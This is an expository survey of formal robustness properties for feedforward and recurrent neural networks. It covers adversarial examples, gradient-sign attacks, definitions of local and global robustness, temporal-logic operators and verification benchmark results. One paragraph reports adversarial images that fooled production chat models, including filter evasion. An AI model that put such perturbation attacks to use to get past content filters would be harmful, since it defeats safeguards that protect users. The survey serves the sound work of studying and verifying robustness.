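# Formal robustness properties of feedforward and recurrent neural networks

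## Background: networks, runs and what it means to verify a property

A neural network is robust if a small change to its input changes its output only a little, at every step of every possible run (computation). The network is a function from numbers to numbers, for instance from the brightness of each pixel in a picture to a score for each kind of object the picture might show. Training adjusts the constants in this function until its outputs fit a collection of examples, but this does not guarantee that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical outputs. Researchers state this requirement as a precise mathematical property so that it can be proved or disproved for a particular network.

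Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image, found by maximising the network's prediction error, could make a classifier give the wrong label. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda and shifted each input value of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They chose the direction of each shift from the slope of the training error with respect to that value, so that every shift increased the error. According to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures, GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person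 can see no difference between them.

Commercial systems have the same weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) subtly altered images and got confident wrong answers from production models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% in tests of identity manipulation and filter evasion.

### Feedforward and recurrent networks

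A feedforward network passes numbers through layers of small units, in one direction only. *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025), a review of the verification literature, describes a unit as multiplying each incoming value by a weight, adding the products and a constant called the bias, and applying an activation function to the sum. The most popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

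Suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output receives the input (1, 2). The first hidden unit has weights 1 and −1 and no bias, so its sum is 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU changes to 0. The second has weights 0.5 and 1 and bias −1, so its sum is 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The output unit has weights 3 and 2 and no activation, so the output is 3·0 + 2·1.5 = 3. If the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the first hidden unit still gives 0 because its sum is still negative. The second gives 1.55, and this change alone raises the output to 3.1.

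A recurrent network has a memory. It takes its inputs one after another and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the notation of Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, the update is

a^(t) = σ(W^aa·a^(t−1) + W^ax·x^(t) + b^a),

where a^(t) is the hidden state after step t, x^(t) is the input at that step, σ is the activation function, the two W's are tables of weights and b^a is a vector of biases. The weights are the same at every step. Someone also has to fix an initial hidden state a^(0), because the first update needs one.

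The smallest useful example keeps a single number as its hidden state and has no activation function at all:

h_t = 0.5·h_(t−1) + x_t, with output y_t = h_t and h_0 = 0.

At each step the network halves its state and adds the new input. With the inputs 1, 0, 2, the state is 0.5·0 + 1 = 1 after step one, 0.5·1 + 0 = 0.5 after step two, and 0.5·0.5 + 2 = 2.25 after step three. The table compares this run with a second one in which every input is larger by 0.1.

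| Step | Original input | Original output | Changed input | Changed output | Gap between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.1 | 2.425 | 0.175 |

The input changes by only 0.1 at every step, but the output gap grows because the network's state retains part of the earlier changes. At step three, the gap is 0.175, with 0.1 from the newest input, 0.05 from the one before and 0.025 from the first. Suppose the largest input change under consideration, ε, is 0.1 per step, and the largest acceptable output change, δ, is 0.2. The first three steps stay within the limit. Determining whether the thousandth step does too requires a proof, which uses a bound from the theory of networks with memory.

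Lin and Hong's networks produce only one output, after the last input, whereas the network in the example above produces one at every step, so a robustness requirement for it has to cover every step.

### Measuring the size of a change

When inputs have more than one component, we need a way to measure whether the difference between them is small. A norm gives the size of a vector, and the distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared components. The L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute value among the components. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (4, −2) differ by (−3, 4), so their L2 distance is √(9 + 16) = 5 and their L∞ distance is 4.

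The choice of norm matters more as the number of components grows. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, each made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. In this setting, no number may change by more than 8/255, or about 0.03. That is a tiny change in the L∞ norm, but if all 3,072 numbers change by the full amount, the L2 distance is about 1.74.

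Goodfellow and his co-authors used this effect to explain the panda case. Consider a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m. An attacker who moves each input by ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The L∞ size of the attack stays at ε however large n is, but the shift in the sum grows in proportion to n. With ε = 0.007, weights averaging 0.01 and the 150,528 input values of a standard ImageNet photograph, the sum moves by about 10.5. On this account, linear arithmetic over many inputs can make a network fragile even without any exotic irregularity. Not every network with many inputs is fragile, however, since the weights may be small or their effects may cancel in later layers.

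### Runs

A run, or execution path, is the sequence of inputs, hidden states and outputs that a network goes through for one input sequence. The original columns of the table above show the first three steps of one run, and the changed columns show those of another. When comparing them, we call the first the reference run and the second the perturbed run.

A trained network of this kind is deterministic because its weights are fixed and h_0 is a constant. The first input determines h_1, then h_1 and the second input determine h_2, and so on, so each input sequence has exactly one run. The phrase "all execution paths" comes from the study of software, where a program may branch. For a deterministic network, it means all admissible input sequences, and which sequences are admissible has to be specified. Lin and Hong admit the infinitely many sequences whose input at each step lies within ε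 of the corresponding input in a given clean sequence.

*Model checking deep neural networks* lists random initialisation and learning among the reasons why networks can behave non-deterministically. These reasons apply during training, but not to the finished networks with constant weights that verifiers normally receive. If a system draws random numbers while it runs, as a chatbot does when it samples its next word, we can treat the draws as an extra input, so that each input sequence again has one run.

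A network's environment adds further choices. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's oldest benchmark, a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. It takes five measurements of an approaching plane, such as distance and relative speed, and gives one of five pieces of steering advice. The next measurements depend on that advice and on what the other pilot does. "All paths" of the combined system must therefore include the other pilot's possible manoeuvres as well as the starting positions.

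Determinism in this strict sense holds for what *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls the theoretical network, a function with constant real-number parameters. But computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place, so two machines that add in a different order can compute slightly different outputs for the same network. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) therefore used one software version as the reference for judging borderline results, but they concede that the verdict on an input extremely close to the limit may still depend on numerical details.

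### Proof, testing and the search for counterexamples

Cordeiro and colleagues state the verification problem using a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. The problem is to determine whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x, where f is the network. For example, P might be that x lies within ε of a certain photograph, and Q that f(x) lies within δ of the network's output for that photograph. P usually admits infinitely many inputs, so testing them all is impossible. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture could take only three values (down by ε, unchanged, up by ε), there would be more than 10^1465 pictures to test.

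A toy network shows how testing, searching and proving differ. Its input x is a single number between 0 and 1, and its output is

f(x) = ReLU(1 − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.335) − 1000·ReLU(0.335 − x)).

The output is zero except for a narrow spike between x = 0.334 and x = 0.336, which reaches 1 at x = 0.335. To check whether the output always stays below 0.5, someone might test the 101 inputs 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. All 101 tests pass even though the property is false, because none of the inputs falls inside the spike.

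Searching for a counterexample is more directed than testing. The usual method starts from some input and follows the slope of the function towards a violation, as the panda attack did. Here the slope is zero everywhere outside the spike, so a search that starts elsewhere has no direction to follow and will probably find nothing. If it does reach 0.335, that disproves the property, because anyone can run the network on that input and see the violation.

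We can prove a property from the network's formula. An example is the weaker property that the output never exceeds 1. Both inner ReLU terms are at least zero, so the expression subtracts non-negative amounts from 1 and the result is at most 1. The outer ReLU cannot raise it above 1. This argument covers every input between 0 and 1, including those in the spike.

Real classifiers show the same gap between tests and guarantees. Salvatore and his co-authors examined an ordinary network that labelled 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly under every permitted change, was 0%. That figure is exact because robust accuracy cannot be lower, but the figures for sturdier networks are only upper bounds. Researchers cannot check every permitted change to a picture, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the picture as robust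 if all of them fail. As Salvatore and his co-authors point out, a better attack might still succeed.

A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, can return one of three answers. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes them as 1 for a proof of robustness, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive attempt. The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues report on awards ten points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it, since it can settle the dispute by producing the input that violates the property. The organisers still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

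### Always, on all paths, and weak until

Ordinary logic is enough to state conditions on a single input and output. For a recurrent network that keeps running, we also need statements about time, which can be written compactly in the symbols of temporal logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), the most popular version in computer science is linear time temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. It treats time as a sequence of separate instants that represent the successive states of one run.

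The operator G, "always", means that a condition holds at every step of a run. While "the freezer is below zero" describes one moment, G(the freezer is below zero) covers the current moment and all later ones, so it is false if the freezer reaches zero even once.

The operator A means that a statement holds on every run from a given state. *Temporal Logics*, a set of lecture slides from Brno University of Technology, calls it a path quantifier. For example, if two chess players never reach checkmate, G(no checkmate) is true of the game they played, even though other moves might have led to checkmate. Once only the two kings remain, A G(no checkmate) is true because no possible continuation reaches checkmate at any step.

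The operator W, "weak until", is for conditions that need to hold only up to some event. The formula p W q is true if p holds at every step before q first holds, or at every step if q never holds. For example, a station barrier should satisfy (the barrier is shut) W (someone inserts a valid ticket). If no passenger ever comes, the barrier stays shut and the formula is still true. With the ordinary "until", written U, the formula would be false in that case, because U also requires that someone eventually insert a valid ticket. W likewise suits robustness, because the outputs of two runs must stay close for as long as the inputs have stayed close, and the inputs may stay close forever.

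In the running example, if every admissible input is non-negative, then A G(y_t ≥ 0) is true. The hidden state starts at zero, and each step halves it and adds a non-negative input, so it never becomes negative. If a sequence beginning with −0.1 is also admissible, the formula is false, and the run on that sequence is a counterexample. Unlike robustness, which compares two runs, this property concerns one run at a time.

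## Robustness around one input

Local robustness concerns a given input x₀ and every input within distance ε of it. The definitions in this section treat a network as a function f that maps each input to one output.

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh et al., 2019) builds such definitions from three parts: a set of admissible inputs, a limit on the distance from x₀, and a condition on the output that separates success from failure. The definitions below differ mainly in the output condition.

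### Four definitions

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions of robustness, each of which requires an output condition to hold for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. Let c be the correct class of x₀, and let f_c(x) be the score that the network gives to class c on input x.

| Definition | Condition on every such x | Extra parameter |
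|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | c has the highest score in f(x) | none |
| Strong classification robustness | f_c(x) > η | η, a threshold for the correct class's score |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ | δ, the largest output change allowed |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x₀‖ | L, the largest ratio of output change to input change |

Strong classification robustness uses the condition f_c(x) > η because gradient-based training can push the score f_c(x) up towards the threshold η. The condition "c has the highest score" is either true or false, so it provides no useful gradient.

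Papers vary in their wording and symbols. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares the class of x with the class the network assigns to x₀ instead of the correct class. These differ when the network misclassifies x₀. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) swaps the Greek letters, using δ for the input change and ε for the output change.

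On the input (1, 2), the small feedforward network from the background section outputs 3. Near that input the first hidden unit stays at zero and the second stays active, so the output is x₁ + 2x₂ − 2. If neither coordinate changes by more than 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.1 + 2·0.1 = 0.3. The network is therefore standard robust at (1, 2) with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, and Lipschitz robust with L = 3 in the L∞ norm. With δ = 0.2 it is not standard robust, because the output at (1.1, 2.1) is 3.3.

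### Which definitions imply which

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because if x lies within ε of x₀, the output changes by at most L‖x − x₀‖ ≤ Lε.

Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness. For example, take g(x) = ReLU(100x) − ReLU(100x − 0.1) around x₀ = 0. The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.1 between x = 0 and x = 0.001, and stays at 0.1 for larger x. It never changes by more than 0.1, so g is standard robust with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. The corresponding Lipschitz constant, L = δ/ε = 2, allows a change of at most 0.002 at x = 0.001, but the actual change is 0.1. For any other fixed L, a steep enough rise to the same height would also violate the Lipschitz bound.

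Casadio and colleagues make the stronger claim that some standard-robust models are not Lipschitz robust for any L. This is true of functions with a jump, such as networks whose activation function returns only the sign of its input. A ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so it always has a Lipschitz constant, though the constant may be too large to be useful.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is at least 0.5 and the scores are probabilities. Classifiers usually produce probabilities with the softmax function, which replaces each raw score s with e^s and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1. If class c has more than 0.5, the other classes together have less than 0.5, so none of them can have a higher score than c.

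This argument fails for a lower threshold. If η = 0.4, a network that assigns probability 0.45 to the correct class and 0.55 to another meets the threshold but misclassifies the input. The converse also fails. If the network assigns 0.4 to the correct class and 0.3 to each of two others, it classifies the input correctly but does not meet the threshold of 0.52 that Casadio and colleagues used.

In general, neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues show this with two hypothetical pictures of a handwritten 7. The network gives the clear one an 85% chance of being a 7. For any δ between 2 and 40 percentage points, a small change that lowers this to 83% satisfies both definitions, and one that lowers it to 45% and changes the answer to 9 violates both.

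The network initially assigns a 51% probability to its chosen digit for the ambiguous picture. If a small change raises this to 91%, the class stays the same, so classification robustness holds, but the 40-point jump violates standard robustness. If a small change lowers it to 49%, the answer becomes 9 and classification robustness fails, even though the probability has moved only two points. Casadio and colleagues prefer standard robustness in both cases, because a picture that could be either digit should be able to change class. The same two changes also distinguish Lipschitz robustness from both classification definitions.

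### When standard robustness fixes the class

Standard robustness guarantees that the class stays the same if the highest score s₁ exceeds the second-highest score s₂ by more than 2δ, where δ bounds the output change in the L∞ norm. Each score can change by at most δ, so the winning class keeps a score of at least s₁ − δ and every other class reaches at most s₂ + δ.

If a network gives two classes scores of 3.0 and 2.5, the margin is 0.5. With δ = 0.2, the first score stays at or above 2.8 and the second at or below 2.7, so the predicted class cannot change. With δ = 0.3, the first could fall to 2.7 while the second rises to 2.8. Standard robustness then no longer rules out a change of class, although in a particular network the class might still never change.

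The factor of 2 applies to the L∞ norm. In the L2 norm, an output change of length δ can reduce the gap between two scores by at most √2·δ, which happens when the higher score falls and the lower one rises by the same amount. With δ = 0.3, that is about 0.42, so the margin of 0.5 would be enough.

For the clear 7 in the earlier example, the runner-up has at most 15%, so the margin is at least 70 points and any δ below 35 points guarantees that the class stays the same. For the ambiguous 7, the margin may be only 2 points, so δ would have to be below 1 point to guarantee this.

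### The experiment of Casadio and colleagues

Casadio and colleagues tested these relations on two sets of small greyscale images: Fashion-MNIST, with ten classes of clothing at 28 × 28 pixels, and a reduced version of GTSRB, with ten classes of German traffic signs at 48 × 48 pixels. For each set they trained a baseline network and three others, each with an added penalty for violating one definition. They searched for violations during training with an attack that repeats the gradient step from the panda example several times. They set ε = 0.1, δ = 10, L = 10 and η = 0.52, and measured distances in L∞.

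They then ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images. To make this feasible, they had reduced the networks to 30 hidden units and ten outputs, with a clamp that keeps each output between −100 and 100. The table gives the percentage of images for which each property held.

| Pictures | Training constraint | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | none (baseline) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
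| Fashion-MNIST | strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | standard | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB | none (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB | strong classification | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB | standard | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB | Lipschitz | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0 |

The Lipschitz-trained networks met standard robustness on 100% and 97% of pictures, far more than the networks trained for standard robustness did, but they never met the Lipschitz property. Casadio and colleagues conclude that one should train for a stronger property to verify a weaker one. In versions with 100 hidden units, Lipschitz training kept accuracy close to the baseline's, at 86.6% against 88.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 93.1% against 92.4% on GTSRB.

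Part of this result is due to the choice of parameters. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, Lipschitz robustness allows the output to change by at most 1, while the standard property, with δ = 10, allows a change of up to 10. The Lipschitz networks were therefore trained to meet a limit ten times tighter at the edge of the permitted region, and tighter still near its centre. It is unclear from the experiment how much of the gain would remain if δ were also 1.

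The zeros in the last column are less surprising given how strict the Lipschitz condition is. For very small changes to the input, a ReLU network is linear, and the condition in L∞ then requires the absolute values of each score's slopes to sum to at most 10 over all 784 pixels, an average of about 0.013 per pixel. Casadio and colleagues say that Lipschitz robustness was not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou, so the zeros may also partly reflect the solver's limits.

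The margin rule explains how a network can be standard robust on every picture but classification robust on only 34%. With δ = 10, standard robustness guarantees that the class stays the same only if the winning score leads by more than 20. The weak effect of strong classification training may have a similar cause. The proof that strong classification robustness implies classification robustness requires the scores to be probabilities. When they are not, a clamped score above 0.52 does not stop another class from scoring 50.

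There was only one network for each combination of pictures and training constraint. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports that certified robustness varies greatly between networks trained from different random seeds, so a difference like 1.5% versus 2.0% means little. The jump from 0.5% to 100% is much harder to attribute to chance.

Random testing gave very different results from the proofs. When Casadio and colleagues sampled random changes within ε, 100% of them satisfied standard robustness and more than 98% satisfied strong classification robustness.

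### Constant networks, wrong answers and changes that matter

A network that always gives the same output satisfies standard robustness for every ε and δ, and Lipschitz robustness with L = 0. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses f(x) = 1 as an example and concludes that a classifier should be both robust and precise.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, combine robustness and accuracy in one measure. They define the robustness radius at x as the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. The astuteness of a classifier at radius r is the fraction of examples that it labels correctly and on which its robustness radius is at least r. At r = 0, astuteness is just accuracy (*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, 2020). A constant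 classifier is perfectly robust, but with ten equally common classes its astuteness is only 10% at every radius.

Astuteness also excludes networks that are robustly wrong. Suppose a network classifies a picture of a cat as a dog with 95% confidence, and gives almost the same output for every picture within ε. It satisfies standard robustness there, as well as any definition that compares the new class with the network's original answer. It fails Casadio and colleagues' definition of classification robustness, which compares the new class with the correct one.

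Casadio and colleagues advise against including the correct answer in every definition of robustness. If the definitions included it, a training penalty for non-robustness would also apply to wrong answers that stay stable under perturbation, and the engineer could no longer weight accuracy and robustness separately. It seems better to treat them as two requirements and report how often a network meets both.

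A harder objection is that some small changes to an input should change the network's output. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5, but robust networks still classified it as a 3. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had described such cases, in which the true label changes but the prediction doesn't, as the complement of ordinary adversarial examples.

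Tramèr and colleagues tested a network for which a proof guaranteed the correct label on 87% of the MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that limit and asked people to label them. The network's label matched the people's on 60% of the digits altered by an automated attack and on 12% of those the researchers altered by hand, which is no better than chance. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even when the alteration led people to choose a different one.

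ε has to be smaller than the smallest change that alters the true class. If two pictures of different classes are at most 2ε apart, the picture halfway between them is within ε of both, so classification robustness would require it to have both labels. When pixels run from 0 to 1, every picture is within 0.5 of a uniform grey one. No network can therefore be classification robust at ε = 0.5 on pictures from two different classes, and 0.4 is not far below that.

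*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), however, concludes that robustness and accuracy need not conflict on ordinary data, because close pictures of different classes are so rare that none appear in the test sets it examines. This does not contradict Tramèr and colleagues, whose altered digits were new pictures outside the test set. An ε small enough for the distances between existing pictures may still be too large for new pictures that someone could draw.

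A better distance would not easily solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Standard robustness helps with ambiguous inputs, where the scores need to move only slightly, but not with the 3 that becomes a clear 5, where the output should change a lot.

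*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that any classifier that gives more than one answer has a point where it is not locally robust, however small ε is. Such a classifier therefore cannot be locally robust at every input. Local definitions avoid this problem because they apply only to chosen inputs.

### Definitions that include confidence

Classification robustness treats all changes of class alike. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, give an example where this seems too strict. A network recognises an aeroplane with 91.37% confidence (the softmax probability times 100), but after a change of 0.007 per pixel, it classifies the image as an automobile with 22.13% confidence. A system that refers low-confidence cases to a person could handle such an error.

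Their grammar for output conditions has two kinds of basic statement. The first requires a weighted sum of raw scores plus a constant to be either > 0 or ≥ 0, as in "class 3 scores higher than class 5". The second compares the confidence in a class with a fixed number. "And" and "or" combine these statements. The table shows four conditions the grammar can express, where "the original class" is the network's answer on x₀.

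| Variant | Condition on every x within ε of x₀ |
|---|---|
| Relaxed robustness | the class is unchanged, or the confidence in the new answer is below τ |
| Strong robustness | if the confidence on x₀ was at least τ₁, the class is unchanged and its confidence is above τ₂ |
| Smoothness | the confidence in the original class changes by less than τ |
| Top-k robustness | the k highest-scoring classes are the same set as before |

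Afzal and colleagues describe smoothness as a simplified form of Lipschitz robustness. However, its bound does not shrink as x approaches x₀, so it is logically closer to standard robustness applied to one class's confidence. Strong robustness resembles the strong classification robustness of Casadio and colleagues, but adds a condition on the original confidence.

For k > 1, top-k robustness and keeping the same class do not imply each other. If 7 and 9 are the top two classes and swap places, top-2 robustness holds although the class has changed. If 7 stays first but 1 replaces 9 in second place, the class is the same but top-2 robustness fails.

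#### From confidence to linear conditions

Softmax contains exponentials, but verifiers work mainly with linear conditions. Afzal and colleagues therefore replace "confidence below τ" with a condition on the difference between the two highest raw scores. For τ = 90, the threshold is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the difference is smaller, the second-ranked class has enough probability on its own to keep the top class's confidence below 90%.

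A proof of the linear condition also proves the original one, but some reported counterexamples may not violate the original condition. With ten classes and a lead of exactly ln 9 over the runner-up, the winning class has 90% confidence if the other eight scores are negligible, but only 50% if all nine rivals have the same score. A counterexample reported for the 90% threshold may therefore have confidence as low as 50%.

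They then attach a few extra layers to the network so that a verifier only has to check one number. For example, to express that class c keeps the highest score, the new layers compute ReLU(f_i(x) − f_c(x)) for every other class i and add the results. The sum is zero exactly when no other class scores higher than c. For the scores 2.7 and 2.8 from the margin example, the sum is 0.1, so the property is violated. Properties that mix "and" and "or" need an additional step that reverses the signal between layers, and they introduce a small adjustable error.

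#### Results

Afzal and colleagues ran 8,870 verification tasks on networks ranging from 512 ReLU units to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These networks are much larger than the 30 hidden units of 2021, but size still limits verification. Of the 18 VGG-16 tasks, 11 ended without an answer at every confidence threshold. Only one of the 18 had a counterexample to ordinary robustness, and the verifier proved relaxed robustness for that task as well at thresholds of 90% and 95%.

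For the traffic-sign networks, 42 of 45 tasks had counterexamples and three timed out, whether the confidence threshold was 0 or 98%. One network correctly classified an 80 km/h sign with 100% confidence, but after a change of 5/255 per pixel it classified the sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence. An operator who checked only low-confidence answers would miss this error.

Strong robustness exposes a different weakness, a large drop in confidence that leaves the predicted class unchanged. In one example, a change of 16/255 to an image of a ship reduced a CIFAR-10 network's confidence in the correct class from 96.17% to 22.21%. The two images do not violate ordinary classification robustness.

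Top-2 robustness was harder to check than ordinary robustness on CIFAR-10. The share of tasks without an answer rose from 13% to 41%, and the share proved fell from 72% to 45%. On MNIST, counterexamples were slightly more common for top-2 robustness (23%) than for ordinary robustness (20%), which is possible because neither property implies the other.

The thresholds need to suit the network. In these tests, the networks' confidence was below 57% on every MNIST picture, so when Afzal and colleagues set τ₁ to 57.5, strong robustness held trivially in every case. Relaxed robustness can also hold trivially, because a network that never reaches confidence τ satisfies it however often its class changes. Like the constant network, such a network passes for a reason unrelated to good behaviour, so it is worth checking how often a network reaches τ before relying on the result.

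### Choosing δ and ε

The output tolerance δ should reflect how serious an error would be in the application. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which checks whether small parts of a network reproduce the behaviour of the whole, uses δ = 0.92 for TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. This value is the network's root mean squared error, so the tolerance matches the size of its typical errors.

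When the output is a quantity rather than a class, a robustness property needs some form of δ. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) used standard robustness for a model car whose network finds the centre of the track in a 112 × 112 pixel image. For an input change of 0.001, a verification tool could only place the horizontal coordinate between 9 and 107. For 0.01, it returned 1 to 112, the whole width of the image. Such tools can overestimate the range, so the network's output may vary less than this, but the bounds were too wide to give a useful δ.

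*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a familiar trade-off in choosing the input tolerance ε. A very small value makes the results trivial, while a very large one admits unrealistic inputs. Many studies take a value from earlier papers. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of ε can decide which of two networks looks better.

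One study searched for the critical ε of each picture, the largest value at which the network's classification provably stays correct, instead of fixing ε. It used 12 ordinary MNIST networks and the first 100 training and 100 test pictures, excluding pictures that a network already misclassified, and searched a grid from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. A network's critical values across all the pictures form its robustness distribution, which gives the share of pictures robust at any ε on the grid.

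At ε = 0.012, a common choice in earlier work, the network "net" was robust on 100% of its training pictures and "relu_4_1024" on 93%. At ε = 0.04 the order reversed, with 49% for "net" and 66% for "relu_4_1024". Which network is better depends on how large the disturbances will be in use, so a percentage at a single ε is not enough to compare them.

The difficulty of a picture also depends on the network. Across pairs of networks, the rank correlation between critical values averaged 0.55 on training pictures and 0.39 on test pictures, where 1 would mean that the pictures had the same order of difficulty for every network. A few fragile pictures chosen using one network are therefore not a reliable test of another.

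For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that one could therefore estimate robustness on new pictures from a modest sample. The evidence for this is limited. Failing to reject a log-normal distribution does not show that it is correct, and with about 100 pictures per network, their statistical test would miss moderate departures from it. The test also measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, so it is a weak check of the fit for the few most fragile pictures, which may matter most for safety.

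The pattern also did not hold reliably for other networks. Most networks trained on adversarial examples did not fit it, and for many of the larger networks the verifier ran out of time or memory near the critical value. For the convolutional traffic-sign networks, this happened on 85% to 100% of pictures, so their curves give only lower bounds on robustness.

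## Robustness over the whole input space

Global robustness applies the condition of local robustness to every pair of close inputs in a domain X, not only to pairs that include one given input x₀. The domain is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input number. For standard robustness, the two formulas are:

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Local, at x₀ | for all x in X: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ |
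| Global | for all x in X and for all x′ in X: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ |

In the local formula, x₀ is a constant. The global formula replaces it with a variable, x′, and adds a second "for all" quantifier. Global class robustness has the same two quantifiers but requires class(x) = class(x′), where class(x) is the class the network assigns to x.

In the small feedforward network from the background section, changing each input coordinate by up to 0.1 near (1, 2) moves the output by at most 0.3, but the same size of change can move it more elsewhere. At (0.5, 0.2), only the first hidden unit is active, so the output is 3x₁ − 3x₂ = 0.9, and at (0.6, 0.1) it is 1.5. Global robustness with ε = 0.1 therefore requires δ to be at least 0.6. A δ of 0.6 is also enough, because the absolute slopes for the two inputs never add up to more than 6.

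### What local certificates leave uncovered

The toy network outputs zero except in a narrow spike around x = 0.335. With ε = 0.001, it is locally robust at all 101 test inputs 0, 0.01, ..., 1, even for δ = 0, because the output is zero throughout each neighbourhood. But these neighbourhoods cover only 20% of the domain. The inputs 0.334 and 0.335 lie in the other 80%, and their outputs are 0 and 1.

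The share of the input space that one local certificate covers shrinks quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. The pictures within 8/255 of one CIFAR-10 picture fill less than one part in 10^3693 of the space of all such pictures, so no feasible number of local certificates could cover that space. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) make the same objection in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, adding that robustness in some neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in others and that verifying even one neighbourhood takes noticeable time.

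Almost all of an image classifier's input space is noise that no camera would record, so a global guarantee covers much more than most users need. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this because the meaningful inputs generally have no formal description. A counterexample to global robustness may therefore be a pair of meaningless images.

### The boundary argument

As we saw, a classifier that gives more than one answer generally cannot be locally robust at every input, so it fails global class robustness. The argument has two premises:

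1. The domain is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece. In a box, for instance, the straight line between any two points stays inside the box.
2. The classifier uses at least two classes on the domain. Say it gives class a at point p and class b at point q.

We can divide the line from p to q into equal steps no longer than ε. The first point has class a and the last has class b, so some two neighbouring points have different classes. They are at most ε apart, which violates global class robustness. For example, if a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 changes its answer at 0.37, then with steps of 0.1 the two points are 0.3 and 0.4.

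The argument works for every ε above zero and assumes nothing about the network's weights, training or continuity.

The first premise fails for data whose domain consists of separate pieces more than ε apart, because a classifier can give each piece its own class without violating robustness. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier fairness verifiers that rely on this, dividing the inputs by categorical features and comparing only inputs from the same part. This division doesn't help when continuous inputs alone should be able to change the class.

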